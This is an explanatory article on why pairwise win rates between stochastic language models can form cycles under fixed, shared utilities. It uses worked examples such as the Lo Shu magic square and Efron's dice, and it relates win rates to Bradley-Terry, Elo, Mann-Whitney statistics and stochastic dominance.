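# Why pairwise win rates between stochastic models can be intransitive even when utilities are fixed

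## What does a win rate between two models measure?

A pairwise win rate is the probability that a rater prefers one AI model's answer to another's when both answer the same prompt. Researchers use win rates to compare language models on tasks that have no answer key, such as drafting a letter or explaining a test result. Win rates don't always rank models from best to worst. Model A can beat model B, and B can beat model C, while C beats A, even when every rater judges every answer by the same consistent standard.

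### From answers to a utility distribution

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software that runs it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the first word of an answer is "Yes" with probability 0.6 and "Possibly" with probability 0.4. If a user asks the same question twice, the two answers have a 48% chance of starting with different words. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the answers may then give quite different advice. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, and the answer hardly varies.

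A model that draws its answers this way is called a stochastic model or, in machine learning, a stochastic policy. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) write it as π(y | x), the probability of answer y given prompt x.

Suppose every possible answer has a utility, a fixed number for how good it is. Every rater uses the same numbers, always prefers the answer with the higher one, and is indifferent between equals. Real raters disagree and make mistakes, and disagreement alone can make majority preferences form a cycle, as Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century. Assuming a fixed, shared utility rules out that explanation, so any remaining inconsistency must have another cause.

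Each answer has a fixed utility, but a stochastic model picks its answers at random, so the utility it produces is random too. The utility distribution of a model on a prompt lists the utilities its answers can have and the probability of each. Suppose that on some prompt, model J gives answers of utility 3, 4 or 5, and model L gives answers of utility 1, 3 or 11, each with probability 1/3. J's answers are consistent in quality, while L's are often poor and occasionally excellent. Comparing an answer from each model is like rolling two three-sided dice, with these utilities on their faces, and seeing which lands higher.

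### The win rate and its older names

Let X be the utility of an answer from the first model and Y the utility of an independently drawn answer from the second. The win rate of the first model against the second is

W = P(X > Y) + ½ P(X = Y),

so a tie counts as half a win. The first model beats the second when W is above 1/2. The second model's win rate against the first is 1 − W, so one of the two always beats the other unless W is exactly 1/2. (Munos and colleagues count exactly 1/2 as a win too, which matters only for dead heats.)

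For J and L there are nine equally likely outcomes:

| | L gives 1 | L gives 3 | L gives 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **J gives 3** | J wins | tie | L wins |
| **J gives 4** | J wins | J wins | L wins |
| **J gives 5** | J wins | J wins | L wins |

J wins five of the nine comparisons, L wins three, and one is a tie. Counting the tie as half a win, J's win rate is 5/9 + ½ × 1/9 = 11/18, or about 0.61, so J beats L.

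An evaluation normally covers many prompts, and Munos and colleagues define the overall win rate as the average of the win rates on the individual prompts. Pooling each model's utilities across prompts before comparing them can give a different result. Suppose J's answers are always worth 8 on an easy prompt and 1 on a hard one, while L's are always worth 9 and 2. L wins every comparison on the same prompt, so its win rate is 1. If we instead compared random draws from the pooled utilities, L's 2 would sometimes be matched against J's 8, and L would win only 3/4 of the time. Because the win rate compares answers to the same prompt, differences in difficulty between prompts do not distort it.

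Statisticians call this quantity the probability of superiority. It is the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of another. For example, a randomly chosen man is taller than a randomly chosen woman about 92% of the time. In *A Critique and Improvement of the CL Common Language Effect Size Statistics*, Vargha and Delaney (2000) proposed a version that works for any measurement whose values can be ordered, including those with ties.

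The same quantity underlies one of the most common tests in applied statistics. *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger* (Mann and Whitney, 1947) introduced a statistic, U, for testing whether two samples come from the same distribution. Frank Wilcoxon had proposed an equivalent test in 1945, and the test is now called either the Mann-Whitney U test or the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. *Mann-Whitney U Test* (Weisstein) describes U as the number of cross-sample pairs in which the first sample's observation is larger, with half credit for ties. Dividing this count of wins by the number of pairs gives the sample win rate.

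We can also compute U from ranks instead of comparing every pair. In order, the six utilities of J and L are 1, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 11. Their ranks are 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4, 5 and 6, because the two 3s share second and third place. J's ranks are 2.5, 4 and 5, which add up to 11.5. Subtracting 6, the lowest total three ranks can have, gives U = 5.5. Dividing by the nine pairs gives 11/18 again.

People who build classifiers know the win rate as the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A classifier that scores medical images for signs of disease raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more diseased cases but also raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the share of diseased cases caught against the share of healthy cases that set off an alarm. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating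 Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, explained to radiologists that the area under this curve is the probability that a random diseased case gets a more suspicious rating than a random healthy one. Their example used 109 brain scans, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, which one reader had rated on a five-point scale. They scored each of the 2,958 abnormal-normal pairs as 1 for a win by the abnormal scan, ½ for a tie or 0 for a loss. The average was 0.893, exactly the area under the curve when straight lines join its points.

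Clinical trials use a closely related measure called the "win ratio". Demler and Demler (2023) explain in *Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio* that it divides the probability that a treated patient does better than a control patient by the probability of the reverse. Without ties it equals W/(1 − W), so it carries the same information as W. Results about rank tests, ROC areas or win ratios therefore apply directly to win rates between independent draws from language models.

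### How often and by how much

J beats L, but L has the higher average utility, at (1 + 3 + 11)/3 = 5 against 4 for J. The win rate measures only how often J's answer is better, while the difference in averages also depends on by how much. L's answer of utility 11 exceeds anything J produces by enough to outweigh L's more frequent losses.

If L's 11 were a 6, its average would fall to about 3.3, below J's. If it were 1,000, the average would rise to about 335. J's win rate would be 11/18 in every case, because L's best answer would still beat all of J's answers and the win rate does not depend on the margin. More generally, any relabelling of the utilities that keeps their order leaves every win rate unchanged. Hanley and McNeil make the same point about the Wilcoxon statistic, which depends on the rankings of the observations and not on their values.

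Using only the order of two outcomes is useful in some settings, because a rater can often tell which of two essays is better without knowing whether it is twice as good. The blog post *Rock, paper, scissors, Wilcoxon test* argues that leaving out the sizes of the differences is really a defect. Its example is a treatment that makes some patients better and others worse, with no way to know in advance who will benefit. Whether the treatment is worth having depends on the sizes of the gains and losses as well as on how many patients fall in each group. A comparison that leaves out the sizes still implicitly trades gains against losses, and the trade-off changes depending on which alternative treatment is being compared.

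Preference data usually record which answer a rater chose, but not how strongly the rater preferred it. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) set two conditions that an evaluation of a model must meet to respect such data. First, when the model and its opponent each always give one fixed answer, the evaluation must rise with the probability that raters prefer the model's answer. Second, when the model, its opponent or the set of prompts is a mixture, the evaluation must be the weighted average of the evaluations for the mixture's components. They proved that the only evaluations meeting both conditions are the win rate against a chosen opponent and variants that apply an increasing function to each preference probability before averaging.

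That is a good reason to report win rates when votes are the only data. It does not show that win rates capture everything worth knowing about a model, because the conditions concern fidelity to the votes, and votes don't record how much better the winning output was. The result also covers only a model's performance against one chosen opponent, not how to rank a whole field of models.

### Transitivity and the Bradley-Terry model

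The ordering of numbers is transitive, meaning that if a is greater than b and b is greater than c, then a is greater than c. Average utilities are numbers, so ranking models by average utility is also transitive, whatever the utility distributions look like.

A relation such as "beats" is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. For win rates, this means that if W(A, B) and W(B, C) are both above 1/2, W(A, C) must be too. The relation is intransitive if it contains a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The definition of a win rate allows cycles because each win rate is computed separately from two whole distributions, and no single number for A is used in both its comparison with B and its comparison with C.

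A popular way to get a ranking out of win rates is to assume that such a number exists. The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor i a positive strength πᵢ and sets the probability that i wins against j at

pᵢⱼ = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

A competitor of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times in four. With scores λ = log π, the same formula becomes pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(λᵢ − λⱼ)), a logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 1/2, which approaches 1 as i's lead grows. Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 in work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, 2023).

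The formula requires the odds to multiply along a chain, which is a stricter condition than transitivity. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath, A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7. The odds are 1.5 and about 2.33, and their product is 3.5, so A must beat C with probability 3.5/4.5, or about 0.778. Transitivity alone would require only a probability above 0.5. The formula fits any two models perfectly, since one gap in scores can match one win rate. Three models have three win rates but only two independent gaps, so the formula fixes the third win rate from the other two, and the observed rate may differ.

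Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players, use the same formula on a different scale. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a draw counts as half a win. A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of 64%, and J's win rate of 11/18 corresponds to a lead of about 79 points. Elo differs in updating the ratings after each game, when the winner takes points from the loser in proportion to how surprising the result was. With a maximum adjustment of 32 points, a favourite expected to score 64% gains about 12 points by winning and loses about 20 by losing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes each update as one small, noisy step towards the scores that best fit the results, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit uses all the results at once. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) likewise treats the two prediction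 rules as mathematically equivalent but fitted and used differently.

The competitors can be individual answers as well as players or whole models. A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Developers usually train it on human choices between pairs of answers, so that applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the two scores predicts which answer people choose.

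### Where win rates appear

The best-known use of pairwise win rates is the public leaderboard. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where visitors enter any prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one or for a tie before learning the models' names. Between April 2023 and January 2024, the site collected about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users on more than 50 models. Its operators first published Elo scores, then switched to Bradley-Terry scores, which they considered better for statistical estimation. The platform, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, still uses anonymous battles and, according to Arena's *FAQ*, Bradley-Terry ratings.

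Human votes are slow and cost money, so many developers use another language model as the judge. In a common design, the judge compares each new model's answers with a fixed baseline model's answers to the same prompts. AlpacaEval, an early benchmark of this kind, used GPT-4 as the judge. Each new model gets one win rate against the baseline, but the judge never compares two new models directly.

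Developers also use win rates to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they collect choices between sampled answers, fit a reward model to those choices, and adjust the language model so that its answers receive a higher average reward. Instead of a reward model, Munos and colleagues trained a network to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and used its predictions to search for a policy with a win rate of at least 1/2 against every other policy. They checked the results on a text-summarisation task by having PaLM 2, a Google language model, compare the trained models' summaries in pairs.

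## How can three models beat one another in a circle when all raters agree?

Nine answers to a single prompt are enough to produce a cycle. Munos and colleagues give an example in an appendix, with three models that each sample one of their own three answers with equal probability. Model A's answers have utilities 2, 4 and 9, model B's have 1, 6 and 8, and model C's have 3, 5 and 7. Each model's average utility is 5. No two answers have the same utility, so ties cannot occur.

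### The three comparisons

Each pair of models has nine equally likely outcomes. For A against B they are:

| | B gives 1 | B gives 6 | B gives 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A gives 2** | A wins | B wins | B wins |
| **A gives 4** | A wins | B wins | B wins |
| **A gives 9** | A wins | A wins | A wins |

A wins five of the nine, so A beats B. For B against C they are:

| | C gives 3 | C gives 5 | C gives 7 |
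|---|---|---|---|
| **B gives 1** | C wins | C wins | C wins |
| **B gives 6** | B wins | B wins | C wins |
| **B gives 8** | B wins | B wins | B wins |

B wins five of the nine, so B beats C. These two results suggest that A should beat C, but it doesn't:

| | A gives 2 | A gives 4 | A gives 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C gives 3** | C wins | A wins | A wins |
| **C gives 5** | C wins | C wins | A wins |
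| **C gives 7** | C wins | C wins | A wins |

C wins five of the nine, which completes the cycle. Each model has a win rate of 5/9, or about 0.56, against the next. If two people bet on which model will give the better answer, the one who chooses second can always pick a model that is more likely to win.

Every rater would fill in all 27 cells the same way and could rank the nine answers from worst to best without contradiction. The cycle appears only when we group the answers into models and count wins. Poddiakov (2018), in *Intransitive Machines*, makes the same point with sets of pencils. Although "longer than" is transitive for individual pencils, "longer more often than" need not be transitive for sets of pencils.

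### Where the argument fails

The argument that A should beat C is valid for single answers. If A's answer is better than B's, and B's is better than C's, then A's is better than C's. Now suppose that all three models answer the prompt at once, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely combinations of answers. A's answer is better than B's in 15 of them, and B's is better than C's in 15.

The argument applies only when A's answer is better than B's and B's is better than C's in the same combination, which happens in 5 of the 27. In all five, A gives its 9 and B gives its 6 or 8. C's answer is better than A's in 15 of the other 22.

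The circle is possible because two events can each happen more often than not without happening together more often than not. If each has probability 5/9, they may coincide as little as 5/9 + 5/9 − 1 = 1/9 of the time. The first two win rates therefore guarantee only that A beats C at least 1/9 of the time. A's actual win rate against C is 4/9, which is above that minimum but below half.

The overlap is small in this example because three of A's five wins over B come when B gives its worst answer, 1. Everything C produces also beats that answer, so beating it is no evidence of how A would do against C. Scientific American's *How Warren Buffett Rigged a Dice Game with Bill Gates* explains a similar set of dice by pointing out that some of the cases in which the first die beats the second are also cases in which it loses to the third. Here, A's 4 beats B's 1 but loses to C's 5.

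The model in the middle can perform the same every time. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) describe a fund manager who rewards whichever broker's portfolio earns the most. Portfolio A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise. Portfolio B always pays $3 million. Portfolio C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. A beats B with probability 2/3, and B beats C with probability 2/3. A beats C only when A pays $4 million and C pays $2 million, which happens with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. So C beats A with probability 5/9, although all three portfolios average $3 million.

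### A majority vote among random draws

Each of the 27 combinations ranks the three models from best to worst. Counting the rankings gives:

| Best | Middle | Worst | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | 5 |
| B | C | A | 8 |
| C | A | B | 5 |
| A | C | B | 5 |
| B | A | C | 2 |
| C | B | A | 2 |

We can treat each combination as a ballot. In the standard example of Condorcet's voting paradox, three voters rank the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB, so that A, B and C each beat the next by two votes to one. Those three rankings make up 18 of the 27 ballots here. A single rater with perfectly consistent standards can therefore produce the same cycle as a divided electorate, because the ballots differ with the models' random draws and not with the voters' opinions. (Munos and colleagues also use the same nine numbers as three people's scores for three fixed answers, which gives the familiar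 kind of cycle caused by disagreement.)

The cycle exists only in the pairwise comparisons. When all three models answer together, A and B each give the best answer in 10 combinations, and C does in 7. C is therefore the least likely to come first, even though it beats A head to head.

### Why ignoring margins allows a cycle

C's five wins over A are by margins of 1, 1, 3, 3 and 5, for a total of 13. A's four wins over C are by 1, 2, 4 and 6, also for a total of 13. The totals must match because the two models have the same average utility. If margins counted, this contest and the other two would be draws. The win rate gives every win the same weight, so C comes out ahead because it wins more often, even though its winning margins are smaller on average.

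A little algebra shows why this matters. Let a, b and c be the utilities of the three answers in one combination. The differences around the circle always cancel:

(a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a) = 0.

The average differences therefore also add up to zero. They can't all be positive, so the models can't form a cycle in average utility.

The win rate replaces each difference with +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and these values don't cancel. If the answers rank ABC from best to worst, then A's beats B's (+1), B's beats C's (+1), and C's loses to A's (−1), for a total of +1. The rankings BCA and CAB also give +1, while the three reversed rankings give −1. In the example, 18 of the 27 combinations give +1 and 9 give −1, so the total averages (18 − 9)/27 = 1/3. Each of the three pairs contributes 1/9 of that average total, which is the difference between winning 5/9 of the time and losing 4/9.

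Margins matter again if we add up the scores of several answers before comparing. *Scientific American* gives a simple example with two-sided dice, where one die always shows 1 and the other shows 0 or 3 with equal probability. The dice are evenly matched in single rolls. With two copies of each, the first pair always totals 2, and the second pair totals more than 2 three times in four. The magazine also shows three dice that form a cycle when rolled singly and the opposite cycle when two copies of each are rolled.

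### An answer's value depends on the opponent

C's answer has a utility of 5 whether it faces A or B. It beats two of A's three answers, the 2 and the 4, but only one of B's, because B's other two are 6 and 8. Quanta Magazine's *The Surprisingly Simple Math Behind Puzzling Matchups* compares this to sport, where an underdog's style of play may happen to work well against a particular stronger team.

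An improvement therefore affects the win rate only if it raises an answer above one of the opponent's. Suppose A's developers raised its middle answer from 4 to 5.5. That answer would now beat C's 5 as well as its 3, so A would beat C with probability 5/9 and the cycle would disappear. A's win rate against B would not change, because 5.5, like 4, is between B's 1 and 6.

### The same cycle with different averages

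The equal averages in the example are not what causes the cycle. Relabelling the utilities without changing their order leaves all three win rates at 5/9, just as it left J's win rate against L at 11/18. The averages, however, can change completely:

| Utilities | A's average | B's average | C's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values, 1 to 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 becomes 90 | 32 | 5 | 5 |
| 6, 7, 8 and 9 become 60, 61, 62 and 63 | 23 | 41 | 23 |
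| 1 and 2 become −100 and −99 | −28.7 | −28.7 | 5 |

Suppose the prompt asks for medical advice. If the best answer identifies a rare disease that all the others miss, it may be worth 90 instead of 9, and A has the highest average. If the top four answers solve the patient's problem and the other five don't, the third set of values may be more realistic, and B has the highest average. If the two worst answers recommend a dangerous dose, C has the highest average because only C never gives either of them.

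Raters who only choose the better of two answers would vote the same way in all four cases, so we cannot tell from their votes which model has the highest average utility, however many votes they cast. Choosing a better scale for utility cannot remove the cycle.

### Efron's dice

The best-known example of such a cycle is a set of four dice invented by the statistician Bradley Efron. Their faces are:

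- Blue: 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0
- Yellow: 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3
- Red: 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2
- Green: 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1

Blue beats yellow, yellow beats red, red beats green and green beats blue, each with probability 2/3, the highest value that all four matchups can share. Yellow always shows 3, so blue beats it by rolling a 4 and red loses to it by rolling a 2. Red beats green when it rolls a 6 (probability 1/3) or when it rolls a 2 and green rolls a 1 (another 1/3). Green beats blue when it rolls a 5 (probability 1/2) or when it rolls a 1 and blue rolls a 0 (another 1/6).

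MathWorks' *Brad Efron's Nontransitive Dice* (2017) works out the odds for every pair. As win rates for the die in each row against the die in each column, they are:

| | Blue | Yellow | Red | Green | Average roll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blue** | – | 2/3 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 2.67 |
| **Yellow** | 1/3 | – | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3 |
| **Red** | 5/9 | 1/3 | – | 2/3 | 3.33 |
| **Green** | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | – | 3 |

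Blue has the lowest average of the four but beats yellow, and yellow beats red, which has the highest average. In both cases the winner is ahead by 1 point two-thirds of the time and behind by 3 points the rest of the time, so its average is a third of a point lower.

A player can also use the dice to swindle an opponent, since whoever chooses second can always take a die that beats the first player's. If they bet a dollar on each roll, the second player can expect to be 36 dollars ahead after 108 rolls. According to *Scientific American*, Warren Buffett once offered Bill Gates a game with dice of this kind and invited him to choose first. Gates became suspicious, examined the dice and insisted that Buffett choose first.

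### History

Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła published the underlying result, now known as the Steinhaus-Trybuła paradox, in a short note in 1959. *Intransitive Dice* (Conrey, Gabbard and colleagues, 2016) recounts that the note showed there are independent random variables X, Y and Z for which X exceeds Y more than half the time, Y exceeds Z more than half the time, and Z exceeds X more than half the time. Butler and Pogrebna describe the result's original application to testing the strength of steel bars. If engineers compare randomly selected bars of three kinds, the first kind can be stronger than the second more than half the time, and likewise the second than the third and the third than the first. Trybuła supplied the details and proofs in later papers, including *On the paradox of three random variables* (1961).

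The numbers in the three-model example come from a much older source. They are the rows of the Lo Shu, an ancient Chinese magic square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 | 1 | 6 |

Poddiakov (2023), in *Self-Similar Structures of Nontransitive Dice Sets*, quotes a puzzle about this square by the mathematician Leo Moser, which Martin Gardner published in *Scientific American* in 1963. Each row is a team of three chess players, and the numbers are their playing strengths. Every player meets every member of the opposing team, and the stronger player always wins, yet the teams beat one another in a circle, each time by five games to four. Nothing in the tournament is random, so the paradox doesn't depend on chance in the comparisons. It would arise in the same way if an evaluator stored three answers from each model and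 compared every pair.

The columns of the square also form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 5/9. *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities* (Vuksanovic and Hildebrand, 2020) traces that set of numbers to a paper by Moser and John Moon.

Efron devised his dice a few years before Gardner popularized them in his December 1970 *Scientific American* column. Gardner returned to the subject in 1974, and Poddiakov credits the two columns with making researchers in many fields aware of intransitivity. Munos and colleagues cite the 1970 column for their example, which uses policies instead of dice.

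Steinhaus and Trybuła required each variable in the circle to exceed the next with probability above 1/2, which is stricter than requiring a win rate above 1/2 when ties are possible. *Local fluctuations, majorization, and nontransitivity in cube tilings of ℤᵈ* (2026) uses arrangements of four-dimensional cubes to construct three scores that meet this condition. All three have the same average, 81/16, and the probabilities of an outright win around the circle are 132/256, 131/256 and 129/256.

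## When is a ranking by win rate guaranteed to be consistent?

Several conditions rule out cycles. Some restrict the models' utility distributions. Others change the comparison, either by giving every model the same opponent or by letting the size of a difference in utility influence the vote. The conditions on utility distributions apply first to answers to a single prompt.

### Stochastic dominance

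Model X stochastically dominates model Y if, for every threshold t, X is at least as likely as Y to give an answer of utility above t:

P(X > t) ≥ P(Y > t) for every t.

Economists call this first-order dominance. An equivalent test is easier to picture. In *Some indices to measure departures from stochastic order*, del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán (2018) line up 20 men and 20 women separately, from shortest to tallest. Each man is taller than the woman in the same position, so the men's heights dominate the women's, even though some women are taller than some men.

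Dominance guarantees a win rate of at least 1/2. The proof uses a third model, Z. When Z gives an answer of utility z, X's chance of beating it, counting a tie as half a win, is

½ P(X > z) + ½ P(X ≥ z).

If X dominates Y, both probabilities are at least as high for X as for Y, whatever answer Z gives, so X's win rate against Z is at least as high as Y's. If Z is a copy of Y that draws its answers independently, Y's win rate against it is 1/2, so X's win rate against Y is at least 1/2. *Comparing Two Samples Through Stochastic Dominance* (Arza, Ceberio and colleagues, 2022) notes that, for continuous distributions, the win rate is above 1/2 unless the two distributions are the same. This is also true when each model has a finite number of possible answers.

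The converse also holds. If X does at least as well as Y against every possible opponent, then X dominates Y. Against an opponent whose answers all have the same utility t, a value that neither X nor Y ever produces, X's win rate is P(X > t) and Y's is P(Y > t). Since X does at least as well against all such opponents, P(X > t) ≥ P(Y > t) at every threshold needed to establish dominance.

Dominance is transitive, because P(X > t) ≥ P(Y > t) and P(Y > t) ≥ P(Z > t) give P(X > t) ≥ P(Z > t). But often neither of two models dominates the other, so the textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) classes dominance as a partial order. *Conditional Precedence Orders for Stochastic Comparison of Random Variables* (2021) describes the trade-off with win rates, which can compare any two models but are not guaranteed to be transitive.

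In the three-model example, dominance ranks no pair at all. Sorting each model's answers shows why:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst answer | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Middle answer | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Best answer | 9 | 8 | 7 |

A is ahead of B on the best and worst answers but behind on the middle one. B is ahead of C on all but the worst answer, and C is ahead of A on all but the best. No model dominates another, because that would require being ahead or tied on all three answers.

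No model in a three-model cycle dominates another. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If A dominated B, A would do at least as well against C as B does, so A would beat C, which contradicts the cycle. B can't dominate A either, because A beats B. The same argument covers the other two pairs.

Relabelling the utilities is another way to check for dominance. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2018) defines dominance as having at least as high an average for every increasing function of the outcome. A model that dominates another therefore has at least as high an average as the other on every scale that keeps the answers in the same order. Different scales could give A, B or C the highest average, so none of them dominates another.

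Dominance is sufficient for a consistent ranking but not necessary. Raising A's middle answer from 4 to 5.5 gives the consistent order A, B, C, even though no model dominates another.

A small change to one model can also reverse dominance. Suppose one model's utilities are uniform between 0 and 1, and another's are uniform between 0 and 0.9. The first model dominates, with a win rate of 0.55. Replacing a random tenth of the second model's answers with answers worth between 1 and 1.5 would make the second model dominate, but would lower the first model's win rate only to 0.495. Arza and colleagues use an equivalent example to prove that no measure can both identify dominance exactly and change only slightly whenever the distributions change slightly.

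### Distributions of the same shape

Win rates cannot form a cycle if the models' utility distributions have the same shape and differ only in position. Model i's utility is then cᵢ + S, where cᵢ is a fixed number and S is random, with the same distribution for every model. Raising cᵢ never lowers the probability of exceeding any threshold, so a model with a higher c dominates one with a lower c and beats it. Ranking by win rate is therefore the same as ranking by c. Trybuła proved this in 1961.

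The win rate depends only on the gap between two numbers, as in the Bradley-Terry model, but it need not be a logistic function of that gap.

The condition requires all the models to be equally variable. J and L do not meet it because L's answers vary far more than J's. Changing a model's temperature will usually violate the condition too.

### Symmetric distributions

Models can differ in variability without forming a cycle if each utility distribution is symmetric about its own centre. Let X be symmetric about m and Y about n, with m greater than n. The difference D = X − Y is then symmetric about d = m − n, so D is below 0 exactly as often as it is above 2d. X's lead over Y is therefore

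P(D > 0) − P(D < 0) = P(D > 0) − P(D > 2d) = P(0 < D ≤ 2d).

A probability can't be negative, so a model with a lower centre never beats one with a higher centre. A cycle would require each model to have a higher centre than the next, which is impossible.

Two models with different centres can still draw. A model that always gives an answer of utility 3 has centre 3, and a model that gives answers of utility 0 or 10 with equal probability has centre 5, but each has a win rate of exactly 1/2 against the other. To exclude such draws, del Barrio and colleagues require each distribution to put some probability arbitrarily close to its centre, on both sides.

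Normal distributions are symmetric, so they can't form a cycle even when their spreads differ. If X and Y are normal with averages μ and ν and standard deviations σ and τ, then

W(X, Y) = Φ((μ − ν) / √(σ² + τ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) gives this formula as the Thurstone model, after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed it in 1927. The win rate is above 1/2 exactly when μ is greater than ν.

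Dominance covers far fewer of these cases, because it ranks two normal distributions only if their standard deviations are equal. In an example from del Barrio and colleagues, X has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, while Y has an average of 116 and a standard deviation of 20. Y beats X about 76% of the time but doesn't dominate it, because Y is more likely to produce very low values. Y falls below 70 about 1% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for X.

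Win rates can give a consistent order even when the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit them. Suppose P, Q and R have normal utility distributions with averages 3, 2 and 1 and standard deviations 0.5, 0.5 and 10. P beats Q with probability 0.92, and Q beats R with probability 0.54. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts from those two figures that P beats R with probability 0.93. The true probability is 0.58, because the utility of R's answers varies so much that P's higher average gives it only a small advantage.

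Win rates depend only on the order of the utilities, so a ranking by win rate is guaranteed to be consistent if a single order-preserving relabelling of the utilities makes every model's distribution symmetric. Demler and Demler use this to rule out cycles among log-normal distributions, which become normal when we take logarithms. In the three-model example, C is symmetric about 5, while A has a long upper tail and B has a long lower one. No order-preserving relabelling could make all three symmetric, because relabelling would preserve the cycle, and symmetric distributions can't form one.

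One skewed model is enough to create a cycle. Suppose a steady model always gives an answer of utility 5, and a variable model gives 1, 6 or 11 with equal probability. Both distributions are symmetric. A third, skewed model gives 4 with probability 0.6 and 12 with probability 0.4. The variable model beats the steady one with probability 2/3, and the steady model beats the skewed one with probability 0.6. The skewed model completes the cycle by beating the variable one with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.6, since it always wins when it gives 12 and wins a third of the time when it gives 4.

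### More than one prompt

If X dominates Y on every prompt, X's average win rate across the prompts is also at least 1/2.

Dominance between the pooled utilities does not guarantee a win rate of at least 1/2 when both models answer the same prompt. Suppose that on three equally common prompts, one model always gives answers of utility 1, 2 and 4, and another always gives 2, 3 and 1. The first model's pooled utilities are 1, 2 and 4, which dominate the second model's 1, 2 and 3. But the second model gives the better answer on two of the three prompts. The dominance proof assumed independent draws, and sharing a prompt makes the two utilities dependent. *Sklar's Theorem in an Imprecise Setting* (2016) states more generally that dominance implies a win rate of at least 1/2 for independent variables but not for all dependent ones.

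Symmetry on each prompt doesn't guarantee a consistent overall ranking either. A model that always gives the same answer to a prompt is trivially symmetric, but three such models, A, B and C, form a cycle if their answers rank ABC, BCA and CAB on three equally common prompts, as in Condorcet's paradox. Symmetry guarantees a consistent overall ranking only if the models' centres are in the same order on every prompt.

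### One fixed opponent

Comparing every model with the same opponent, Z, always gives a consistent ranking. For an answer of utility u, let

G(u) = P(Z < u) + ½ P(Z = u).

This is the chance that the answer beats a random answer from Z. Averaging it over X's answers gives X's win rate:

W(X, Z) = E[G(X)].

G is Z's cumulative distribution function, except in how it treats ties. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) calls G(u) the "calibrated reward" of an answer. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves the same formula and uses it to study systems that draw several answers and return the one a reward model scores highest.

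Each model now has one number, its average of G, and numbers can't form a cycle. This remains true when we average over many prompts. The order, however, depends on the opponent:

| Fixed opponent | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 4/9 | 5/9 | C, A, B |
| B | 5/9 | 1/2 | 4/9 | A, B, C |
| C | 4/9 | 5/9 | 1/2 | B, C, A |

Every ranking in the table is consistent, but each contradicts a head-to-head result. With A as the opponent, for example, C ranks above B even though B beats C. Answers of utility 5, 6, 7 and 8 all win against A with probability 2/3, because each beats A's 2 and 4 and loses to its 9. B therefore gets no credit for its 6 and 8 being better than C's 5. The choice of baseline affects single-baseline leaderboards in the same way.

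### Raters who respond in proportion to the gap

So far every rater has always chosen the better answer, however small the difference. Suppose instead that a rater prefers an answer of utility x to one of utility y with probability

½ + k(x − y),

where k is small enough to keep the result between 0 and 1. Averaging over both models' answers gives

W(X, Y) = ½ + k(average utility of X − average utility of Y).

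Only the averages matter, so a cycle is impossible. (A theorem covered in a later section shows that any transitive comparison can likewise be reduced to one number per model.)

This rule would be a strange way for people to judge essays. If utilities range from 1 to 9, k can be at most 1/16. At that value, a rater would pick the better of two essays only about 56% of the time when they are one unit apart, but every time when they are eight units apart.

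The rule fits exactly, however, when answers are either right or wrong. If a right answer has a utility of 1 and a wrong one 0, a consistent rater always prefers right to wrong and is otherwise indifferent, which is the linear rule with k = ½. Demler and Demler show that if X is right with probability p and Y with probability q, X's win rate is (1 + p − q)/2. Ranking by win rate is then the same as ranking by accuracy, whatever the number of prompts.

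### Raters who make mistakes

The simplest noisy rater picks the worse answer a fixed fraction e of the time, regardless of the gap in utility. This changes a win rate of W to e + (1 − 2e)W, assuming there are no ties. With 20% errors, a win rate of 5/9 falls to about 0.53. As long as e is below 1/2, the same model in each pair still wins more than half the time, so any cycle remains.

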